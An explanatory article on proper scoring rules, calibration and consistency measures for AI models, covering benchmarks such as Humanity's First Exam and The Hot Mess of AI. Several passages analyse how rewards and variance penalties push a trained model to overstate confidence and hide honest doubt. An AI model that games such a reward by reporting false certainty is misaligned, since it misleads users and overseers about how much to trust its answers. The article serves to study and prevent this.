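# Rewarding honest uncertainty in AI models without treating it as unreliability

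## Uncertainty, calibration and scoring rules

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, while an ordinary forecast gives only a yes or a no. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day is dry, the forecast may still have been a good one, because about three in ten of the days that deserve a 70% forecast are dry. The public guide *Probability of precipitation* describes the usual mistake, which is that people who stay dry feel the forecast should have been zero and people who get wet feel it should have been 100%. In *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, Ebert (2007) asked a workshop on checking forecasts whether an 80% chance of rain was a good forecast if it rained. The choices were yes, no and don't know, and "don't know" is the best answer after a single day.

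One day's weather gives a little evidence about which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the first gave a 70% chance of rain, a rival gave 40%, and the day was dry. The first forecaster gave a dry day a probability of 0.3 and the rival gave it 0.6, so the result favours the rival by two to one. That is far too little to settle who is better, but such ratios multiply from day to day and can settle it over a season. A single day can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

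Checking a probability forecast also requires an exact definition of the event. The US National Weather Service's *Product Guide* counts rain as at least 0.01 inches during a set period at any given point in the forecast area. The American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* (2008) lists four ways to read a 30% forecast for Boston, including rain over 30% of the city and rain for 30% of the time. The correct reading is that each location in the area has a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer before anyone can check an AI model's probabilities.

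### How AI models express uncertainty

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. To write an answer, the software draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random drawing, called sampling, is the main reason the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. At 1.0 the software uses the model's own probabilities, and lower values make the most likely pieces even more likely to be drawn.

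*The One-Word Census* (2026) used sampling in this way to compare 105 language models. It gave each model 96 short prompts, such as "Name a color" and "Name a river", eight times each at temperature 1.0, and asked for one-word answers. If a model answers "blue" five times and "red" three times, its answers vary but none is wrong. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia five times and Sydney three times, three of its answers are wrong. *Spread* is a neutral word for any variation in what a model puts forward, whether across repeated answers or within a single stated distribution, such as "70% Canberra, 30% Sydney".

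A model can also express uncertainty in a single answer through stated confidence, a probability that it reports alongside an answer or event, as in "Canberra, 90%". The model generates that number as text, like the rest of the answer, so nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for answers and confidences on multi-step factual questions. The model answered 39.7% correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

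Training can change both a model's answers and its confidence in them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the algorithm optimizes only the average reward, the model tends to acquire any habit that raises it, whether or not the designers wanted that habit.

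The most common reward for training models to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On a question where a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Damani and colleagues point out that this reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same score as an error. When no program can check the answer, developers often use a reward model instead, which is a second model trained on preference judgments to grade outputs. The main model then learns to produce whatever the reward model grades highly.

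### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over the long run, rain should fall on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast. Similarly, if a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence each, about 80 of the answers should be correct. Judging calibration therefore requires both the forecasts and the outcomes.

Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast distribution is, regardless of the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast is sharper the closer it is to 0% or 100%. In a town where it rains on 60 days out of 200, one forecaster says 30% every day. A second says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second is sharper and far more useful to anyone planning outdoor activities. A third forecaster who says 0% or 100% every day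 is sharper still, even if those forecasts are often wrong.

Sharpness is desirable only in forecasts that are also calibrated. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) bases its method for comparing forecasters on this principle.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a function that grades a stated probability or distribution once the outcome is known. Some scoring rules give forecasters an incentive to report something other than what they believe. Acting on that incentive is called hedging. Cautious wording that matches the forecaster's belief is not hedging, even if it sounds vague.

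A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Papers differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats them as penalties and notes that most recent work does the same. The two scores below are penalties.

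Let p be the reported probability of rain, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference:

(p − y)²

The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If p is the forecast probability of rain, the score is −log p if it rains and −log(1 − p) if it stays dry. The log score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives rain a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty if it rains.

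The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes a few lines. Let q be the true probability of rain. With probability q it rains and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it stays dry and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so it is the same for every report. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only at p = q. In practice forecasters do not know the true probability, but the same algebra applies when q is the forecaster's own belief, so she expects to score best by reporting that belief.

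The table works through the case q = 0.7, with natural logarithms for the log score.

| Reported probability of rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if dry | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

The honest report of 0.7 has the best expected score under both rules, but on most days a claim of certainty scores better. When it rains, seven days in ten, the forecaster who claimed certainty scores 0 and the honest one scores 0.09. The honest forecaster does better on average only because the penalty for certainty is so large on the three dry days. Over a handful of questions, an overconfident forecaster can therefore easily look better than an honest one.

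The table also shows that even a perfect forecaster does not score zero. The remaining 0.21 is q(1 − q), which comes from the unpredictability of the event itself. This term ranges from zero for a certain event to 0.25 for a fair coin toss. A Brier score therefore means little without knowing how hard the questions were, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations.

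The Brier and log scores penalise errors of confidence differently. If the true probability q is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from it, and each adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. Under the log score, the report of 0.5 adds about 0.08 and the report of 0.9 adds about 0.15. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) notes more generally that the log score penalises overconfidence severely, while the Brier score penalises overconfidence and underconfidence similarly.

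Some other natural-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the distance between p and y, without squaring it. With q = 0.7, an honest report would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1.0 only 0.30, so forecasters would do best to claim certainty whenever they thought rain more likely than not. A plain accuracy score, which counts only whether the outcome reported as more likely happened, is proper but not strictly proper. Reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 1.0 would all get the same score, so a forecaster would neither gain nor lose by reporting honestly.

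### Origins

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau developed the Brier score to address the long-disputed problem of how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that existing systems led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way.

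Brier's example was ten rain forecasts with a score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Both scores are twice what the modern formula gives, because Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". He also wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

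Probability forecasts reached the wider American public in 1966, when the Weather Bureau began its nationwide programme, according to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)*.

The theory of scoring rules developed alongside their use. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956, though the term "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. In 1971, Leonard Savage made proper scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. In a 2005 report that became a widely used journal article in 2007, Gneiting and Raftery extended the mathematics to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity.

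Their central theorem explains where proper scoring rules come from. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, it can be pictured with a curve G(p) that bends upward everywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster who reports p is scored using the tangent to the curve at p. The reward is the tangent's height at 1 if it rains and its height at 0 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is q therefore expects a reward equal to the tangent's height at q. Each tangent lies below the curve except where they touch, so the forecaster maximizes the expected reward by reporting q. The curve G(p) = p² − p produces the Brier score with its sign reversed.

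Every such curve gives a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many to choose from. All of them rank the ideal forecaster first, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in different orders, even with unlimited data.

### Two meanings of "reliability"

Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", which the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines as agreement between the forecast probability and the mean observed frequency. By this definition, a forecaster who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly reliable.

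In AI testing, "reliability" usually means something close to consistent correctness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term from safety engineering and applies it to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The paper divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when things go wrong. It treats calibration as one component of predictability.

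An agent can be reliable in one of these two senses and unreliable in the other. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its runs at every task and states 70% confidence each time is perfectly reliable in the meteorologists' sense, but its consistency is only 0.16 out of 1. An agent that always succeeds on seven tasks in ten, always fails on the other three, and always states 100% confidence has a consistency of 1, but its stated confidence is 30 percentage points higher than its overall success rate.

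"Consistency" also has two meanings. Murphy used it for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgment, which hedging breaks. In AI testing, it means giving the same answer, or an equally correct one, across repeated runs and equivalent prompts.

Some uses of AI require consistency. Flight software has to respond the same way every time, and people who use an agent to approve or deny requests will not trust it if its decisions change from run to run. But when the available evidence leaves a question open, an honest answer has to show some spread across possible answers, and penalizing all spread would push models toward false certainty. Evaluators and reward designers therefore need to distinguish spread that honestly reports uncertainty from inconsistency on questions the model can answer, and to score each without teaching overconfidence.

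## Telling uncertainty from inconsistency in repeated answers

Suppose an evaluator asks a model the same yes-or-no question ten times and gets seven yeses and three noes. The model may not know enough to settle the question, in which case the split may accurately reflect its uncertainty. Or it may know the answer and have made three mistakes. The spread across the repeated answers is the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs more information about the question, the model and the test conditions to tell them apart.

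### A procedure for diagnosing spread

The evaluator should first check whether the question has one correct answer. "Name a color" has many acceptable answers, so varied answers are not a fault. "Will it rain in Boston tomorrow?" has one correct answer, but nobody can know it yet, so the best reply is a probability. Other questions seem to have one correct answer but omit something the answer depends on. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report on chatbots by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that several models gave one blanket answer to questions where the rules differ among the UK's four nations. If a model gave the English rule on one run and the Scottish rule on the next, the fault would lie partly in the question. The evaluator could then name the nation in the question, or accept only answers that mention the difference.

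If the question has a definite answer, the evaluator next needs to know whether the model can get it right. One correct answer in several attempts is good evidence that it can when luck is unlikely to produce that answer, as with a long number. It is poor evidence on a multiple-choice test, because with four options, random guessing gets at least one of four attempts right 68% of the time.

A better test is to ask the model many two-option questions, run each one many times, and check how often the most common answer is right. Suppose that answer appears in 70% of the runs on every question. If the model knows the answers but sometimes slips, its most common answer will be right on nearly every question. If the 70% reflects well-calibrated uncertainty, its most common answer will be right on only about 70% of the questions, and extra runs will not help. Voting across runs therefore removes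 errors caused by inconsistency, but not those caused by ignorance or by something the model has learned wrongly.

This test needs many runs. A model that is right on 90% of runs has a 66% chance of making no errors in four runs. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

The evaluator should also find out where the variation appears. Repeated runs of one prompt show only the effect of sampling, while paraphrases show whether the wording matters. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 70% of runs across ten wordings. It might be right 70% of the time on each wording. Or it might always be right on seven wordings and always wrong on the other three. With correct answers coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the total variance is 0.21 either way, and it splits into two parts:

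total variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the wordings' averages

In the first case, all of the 0.21 comes from answers varying under the same wording, which is consistent with either doubt or random slips. In the second case, it all comes from answers changing between wordings, so the model is reacting to phrasing that should make no difference. An evaluator who tried only one wording would see no spread in the second case.

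Answers from chatbots that search the web may also vary because different runs retrieve different pages. They may change from one day to the next because a policy has changed, a search returns something new, or a company has updated its model. Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. One of the five criteria was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and across different ways of asking.

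The models answered many of the questions accurately, but the team found clear inconsistencies in a few cases, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how common such failures are. The team also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, so a model that never changes its answer may be repeating a rule that no longer applies. To separate these causes, an evaluator can ask each question several times a day, save the retrieved pages and rerun the question with the same pages. If the answers still vary, the variation comes from the model.

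Finally, the evaluator should check whether the model states its uncertainty or only shows it by changing its answer. Most users see only one answer, so they will learn of the doubt if the model says "yes, 70%" every time, but not if it says a flat "yes" on seven runs and a flat "no" on three.

Asking for a probability with each answer also makes it possible to detect some overconfidence without an answer key. When each question has one correct answer, a model's average accuracy cannot be higher than the average share of runs in which it gives its most common answer. If that share is 60% and the model's stated confidence averages 95%, the model must be overconfident. Passing this check does not show that a model is well calibrated, because a model that gives the same answer to a question every time with 95% confidence will pass even if it is wrong on half the questions.

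| What the evaluator finds | Diagnosis | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers are acceptable | Harmless variety | Grade each answer on its own merits |
| The most common answer is nearly always right, but some runs miss it | Inconsistency | Count how often every run is right |
| Answers change with the wording | Inconsistency | Count how often every wording gets a right answer |
| Answers change with the retrieved pages | Possibly a sound response to new evidence | Rerun with the same pages |
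| The most common answer is right about as often as its share of runs, and the model gives flat answers | Uncertainty that the model shows but does not state | Ask for probabilities and score them |
| The model states much the same probability on every run | Stated uncertainty, if the probabilities prove accurate | Score the probabilities with a proper scoring rule |
| Every run gives the same wrong answer | Consistent error | Check against an answer key, since repetition cannot reveal it |

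### Easy questions and Humanity's First Exam

When a question has a definite answer and is well within a model's ability, an evaluator can reasonably demand a correct answer every time. On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark based on this standard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 elementary prompts in 20 categories, including counting objects, simple arithmetic and following formatting rules. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

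The benchmark compares two measures. Pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass^k, which the paper writes with k as a superscript, is the share on which all k attempts are correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k = s^k.

With s = 0.97 and four attempts, pass@4 is over 99.999% and pass^4 is 88.5%. A model can therefore look nearly perfect on pass@4 while failing more than one question in ten on pass^4.

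The prompts come in 136 families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. These variations are looser than paraphrases, so some may be harder than others. A model passes a family under the strict measure, family pass^4, only if it solves all four prompts across repeated attempts.

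Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient measure, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. The gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol, also from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

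The team kept an original question only if at least one of five models, all available by mid-2026, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also required that a failure look absurd to an ordinary person. Because of this selection, these figures do not estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general.

The errors also seem to cluster in certain families. Suppose passing a family takes four correct attempts at each of its four variants, or sixteen correct answers. If a model got 3% of answers wrong at random, it would fail about 39% of the families. The top five models failed only about 14%, so their wrong answers must have fallen in relatively few families, where roughly one answer in five was wrong. That pattern suggests difficulty with particular tasks more than random slips.

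The kinds of error also suggest that some changing answers reflect real uncertainty. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31%, and miscounting objects, at 23%. A model that cannot make out a picture clearly may be uncertain how many mugs are in it, even though a person would not be, and its answers would then change because of that uncertainty. Users still need the right number, so the exam is right to count the failure. But pass^k gives the same mark to "four" and "four, though I'm only 60% sure", although the second answer would be more useful to them.

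This omission matters more as questions get harder. Take a set of questions with two possible answers, and a model that gives one answer a 70% chance on each. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that the answer it favours is right on 70% of the questions. If it samples its answers from this belief, the probability that all four runs are right is

0.7 × 0.7⁴ + 0.3 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.17.

The first term covers the questions on which the favoured answer is right, and the second covers the rest. If the model instead gives its favoured answer every time, it passes 70% of the questions, which quadruples its score even though it has learned nothing new. Pass@4 reverses the ranking, with 92% for sampling and 70% for the fixed guess.

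| Probability the model gives its favoured answer | All four runs right, with a fixed guess | All four runs right, sampling from belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% |

When a model should be nearly certain of an answer, giving the same guess every time barely raises its consistency score, and a low score mostly reflects real failures. Consistency tests therefore suit easy questions with determinate answers. On hard questions, they mainly reward a model for settling on one guess, unless the evaluator also scores confidence.

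Giving the same guess every time is not in itself dishonest. If a user wants a one-word answer, the favoured answer is the best choice, because on a single run it is right 70% of the time, against 58% for sampling. But if a developer trains a model on a score that gives no credit for adding "about 70% sure", training does nothing to preserve that information, and the model may lose it.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

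Researchers also use spread to describe how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They used a standard result from statistics. For numerical answers to a question with a known correct answer,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and their average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and higher values mean a larger share of its error comes from variation between runs.

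A small example shows what the measure does to an uncertain model. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, coded as 1, and the model's belief in yes is 0.7. If it samples flat answers, it says 1 on 70% of runs and 0 on the rest:

- The average squared error is 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.
- The average answer is 0.7, so the squared bias is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
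- The error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7.

If the model instead states 0.7 on every run, the squared error falls to 0.09 and the variance to zero, so its error-incoherence is 0. The model's belief is the same in both cases, and the measure therefore depends heavily on whether the evaluator lets the model express doubt within an answer.

The example also shows that bias can be hard to interpret. The paper associates bias with systematic failure, but here the entire error of 0.09 is bias, and it comes from a model that consistently reports honest doubt. A model that was confidently and consistently wrong would also have an error-incoherence of 0, so this ratio can't distinguish the two models, although the size of their error can.

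Hägele and colleagues let the leading models express doubt on multiple-choice questions by asking for a probability for each option, and they found much the same pattern when they asked for a single choice. Under the probability format, a model that repeated the same 70% on every run would contribute no variance. The variance they measured came from changes in the stated probabilities, as when a model gives one option 90% on one run and 20% on the next. Such changes are a form of inconsistency, though some may come from differences in the prompts, since the team varied the worked examples as well as the random draws.

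The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 but are now well behind the best models. The tasks included GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; MMLU, a test of general knowledge; SWE-bench, which requires models to fix real software problems; and questions about safety-related behaviour. The team generally took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. The main measure for multiple-choice questions used a decomposition based on the log score, and a version based on the Brier score gave similar results.

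#### Longer reasoning

The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions a model reasoned about for longer, across the multiple-choice tasks. On the coding tasks, it rose with the number of actions the model took. For Qwen3, the relationship was nearly the same at every model size, even though the larger models were more accurate.

Difficulty could also explain the result, since models reason longer on harder questions. The researchers acknowledge this and call the result perhaps unsurprising. To control for difficulty, they split the runs of each question at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones but similar average accuracy.

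A critic replied online that this control is not enough. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long chain can lead to any of them. Longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. The critic does not dispute the correlation, but the objection weakens the claim that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. Testing that claim would require changing the length of reasoning directly. The team came closest to this by raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer. This improved accuracy and slightly *reduced* error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

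More mistakes do not automatically mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. With flat yes-or-no answers, error-incoherence on a single question equals the share of runs that are correct, as the 0.7 in the example illustrates, so it falls as the model gets worse. This weakens another critic's argument that the length result is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are what variance measures.

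#### Larger models

The findings on model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed flat or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

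The original presentation emphasized the cases where larger models were more incoherent, and critics objected both to this emphasis and to the word "coherence". In ordinary use, a coherent agent is one whose actions fit together towards some end. The paper's ratio measures something much narrower, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0099 has a total error of only 0.01, but its error-incoherence is 0.99. A broken program that prints the same wrong answer to every question scores 0. Critics also pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to randomize, so a perfect player could look incoherent.

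Members of the team accepted that the term had caused confusion. They had measured whether a model's errors agree across samples, not how few errors it makes or whether its errors within a single run fit together. They defended the ratio as describing what kind of errors remain, and argued that developers work hard to reduce total error but do little to change how it divides between bias and variance. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and call its relationship with model intelligence inconsistent. They still call the tendency for variance to dominate errors on long tasks their most robust finding.

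The revisions make the study more useful for diagnosing variation, since its data support only the narrower claim. That claim gives evaluators a reason to expect more variation on questions that need long reasoning, and to take more samples there, but it does not show how much of that variation is a fault. The method also needs a correct answer for every question and assumes that the answer involves no chance. On a question about tomorrow's weather, the formula would count the weather's unpredictability as the forecaster's bias.

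In a further experiment, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change. Averaging therefore makes a model's answers more consistent but does not correct its systematic errors. It is also practical only where a model can try again, and an agent often cannot after sending an email or deleting a file.

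### Scoring consistency and confidence separately

This example combines the two worked examples. A calibrated model faces many yes-or-no questions and assigns its favoured answer to each a probability of 0.7, so that answer is right on 70% of them. The table compares three ways of answering.

| Way of answering | Average squared error | Variance | Error-incoherence | All four runs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
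| Sample a flat answer from the belief | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Always give the favoured answer flatly | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Always give the favoured answer and state 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

Error-incoherence for the sampler is now 0.5 because the set includes questions on which its favoured answer is wrong. Both consistency measures, in the last two columns, give the flat guess and the honest statement of doubt the same score. Only the squared error (the Brier score) separates them. A penalty on variance alone would also give the model no reason to prefer stating its doubt honestly to making a flat guess.

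Research on AI agents in 2026 has moved towards reporting consistency and uncertainty side by side. The consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use gives a perfect score to an agent that fails a task on every run, so it has to be read alongside a success rate. They also measure calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

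An agent can be calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures, or the reverse. An agent that states its overall success rate on every task is calibrated, like the forecaster who says 30% every day, but doesn't help a supervisor decide which results to check. An agent that states 99% on every success and 95% on every failure discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. A supervisor could still use its numbers to choose what to check first, but would be wrong to treat them as the actual chances of success.

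*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It uses "all-of-k" for the requirement that every repeated trial succeed. For agents, success includes leaving stored data in the correct state and causing no side effects, so an agent that books the right flight on all four runs but also cancels a hotel on two of them would fail. It covers calibration and discrimination separately, under predictability.

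*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists consistency across equivalent inputs and accuracy of confidence as separate measures, alongside success across runs and compliance with rules. Testers set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. The paper rejects a composite score, under which an agent could make up for less accurate confidence by guessing more consistently. With a separate minimum for accuracy of confidence, an agent that claims certainty but is wrong three times in ten can fail however consistent its answers are.

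## How a penalty on variance changes the best report

An evaluator can report consistency and accuracy of confidence separately, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each output. A designer who wants a more consistent model might therefore add a penalty on variance to the accuracy score. The effect depends on which variance the penalty covers. If it covers the uncertainty a model states, the model scores best by being overconfident. If it covers differences between runs that found different evidence, the model scores best by being underconfident. Honesty remains the best strategy if the penalty covers only random differences between runs with the same evidence.

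Let q be the model's belief that an event will happen and p the probability it reports. As the propriety proof showed, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Each penalty adds a term, and the best report is the one with the lowest expected total. The formulas for the three penalties are original, apart from the general results credited to their authors. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so the formulas are a better guide to the direction in which a penalty pushes a model than to the numbers it will report.

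### Paying only for the likelier answer

Suppose first that the only reward is the usual 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with no Brier score. "I don't know" then earns nothing, and any confidence stated beside an answer has no effect on the reward, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 can do no better than answering a flat "yes".

This reward also discourages spread across repeated answers, although it contains no variance penalty. If the model says yes on a share s of its runs, its expected reward is

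sq + (1 − s)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + s(2q − 1).

For any belief q above 0.5, the reward rises steadily with the share s, so the best share is 100%. That holds even at q = 0.51, where the gain is tiny. If an evaluator read the shares of repeated answers as the model's confidence, a perfectly trained model would look certain about events it gave a probability barely above 0.5.

### Case 1: penalizing stated uncertainty

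The quantity p(1 − p) measures how much uncertainty a report states. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A designer who wants decisive answers might add λp(1 − p) to the Brier score, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expected total is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + λp(1 − p).

For λ below 1, this is a U-shaped curve in p. Its slope is 2(p − q) + λ(1 − 2p), which is zero at

p = (q − λ/2) / (1 − λ).

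If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the best report is 0 or 1. Rearranging it shows the effect more plainly:

p − 0.5 = (q − 0.5) / (1 − λ).

The penalty multiplies the best report's distance from 50%. At λ = 0.5 it doubles that distance, so the best report is 0.9 for a belief of 0.7, and 1 for any belief of 0.75 or more. With a belief of 0.7, the honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a penalty of 0.105, for a total of 0.315. A report of 0.9 has a worse expected Brier score, 0.25, but its penalty is only 0.045, so the total falls to 0.295.

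| Belief | Best report, λ = 0.1 | Best report, λ = 0.25 | Best report, λ = 0.5 | Best report, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 1, the penalty turns the Brier score into the absolute distance between p and the outcome. This score is improper because forecasters do best by claiming certainty whenever they think one outcome is more likely than the other. When λ is above 1, the curve of expected score against p bends downward instead of upward, so the best report is always 0 or 1.

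A general theorem covers this result. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, studied reporters who receive a strictly proper score plus some other payoff that depends on the report. If the other payoff has any slope at the honest report, honesty stops being optimal, however little weight the payoff carries. They credit the core of this result to earlier work by Craig Boutilier. For small weights, they show that the best report shifts by

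weight × slope of the extra payoff / curvature of the expected score.

Here the slope at q = 0.7 is 0.4 and the curvature is 2, so λ = 0.1 should move the report by 0.02. The exact shift is 0.022.

A designer who watched only the average Brier score would probably miss a small distortion of this kind. Lovén and Tarkoma also show that the reporter's expected score worsens only with the square of the weight. With λ = 0.1 and a belief of 0.7, the expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to about 0.2105.

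Anyone who knows λ can work out the belief behind most reports, but not behind reports of certainty. At λ = 0.5, beliefs of 0.75 and 0.99 both produce a report of 100%, so no later correction can tell them apart.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) tested a more extreme relative of this penalty. It rewarded models only for low entropy, which means concentrating probability on few possible continuations of the text. The reward included no information about which answers were right. Scores still rose on several mathematics and science tests, although some of the largest gains came from models that had struggled to follow the instructions before training. The paper argues that confidence is a reasonable reward because it correlates strongly with accuracy, and it names overconfidence as a potential pitfall. The higher scores are compatible with the algebra above, since settling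 on a favoured answer can raise accuracy, but they don't show whether a model still distinguishes a 70% chance from a certainty.

### Case 2: penalizing random noise

Now suppose that the model has the same evidence on every run, but random error makes its reports vary around an average r with variance v. The expected Brier score is

(r − q)² + v + q(1 − q).

A penalty of λv changes the middle term to (1 + λ)v. With or without the penalty, the total is lowest when r = q and v = 0, so the best strategy is to state the same honest probability every time.

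The Brier score therefore already penalizes noise. If a model's belief is 0.7 but it reports 0.6 on half its runs and 0.8 on the other half, the variance v is 0.01 and the expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.22. A penalty with λ = 1 would strengthen this existing incentive by raising the total to 0.23.

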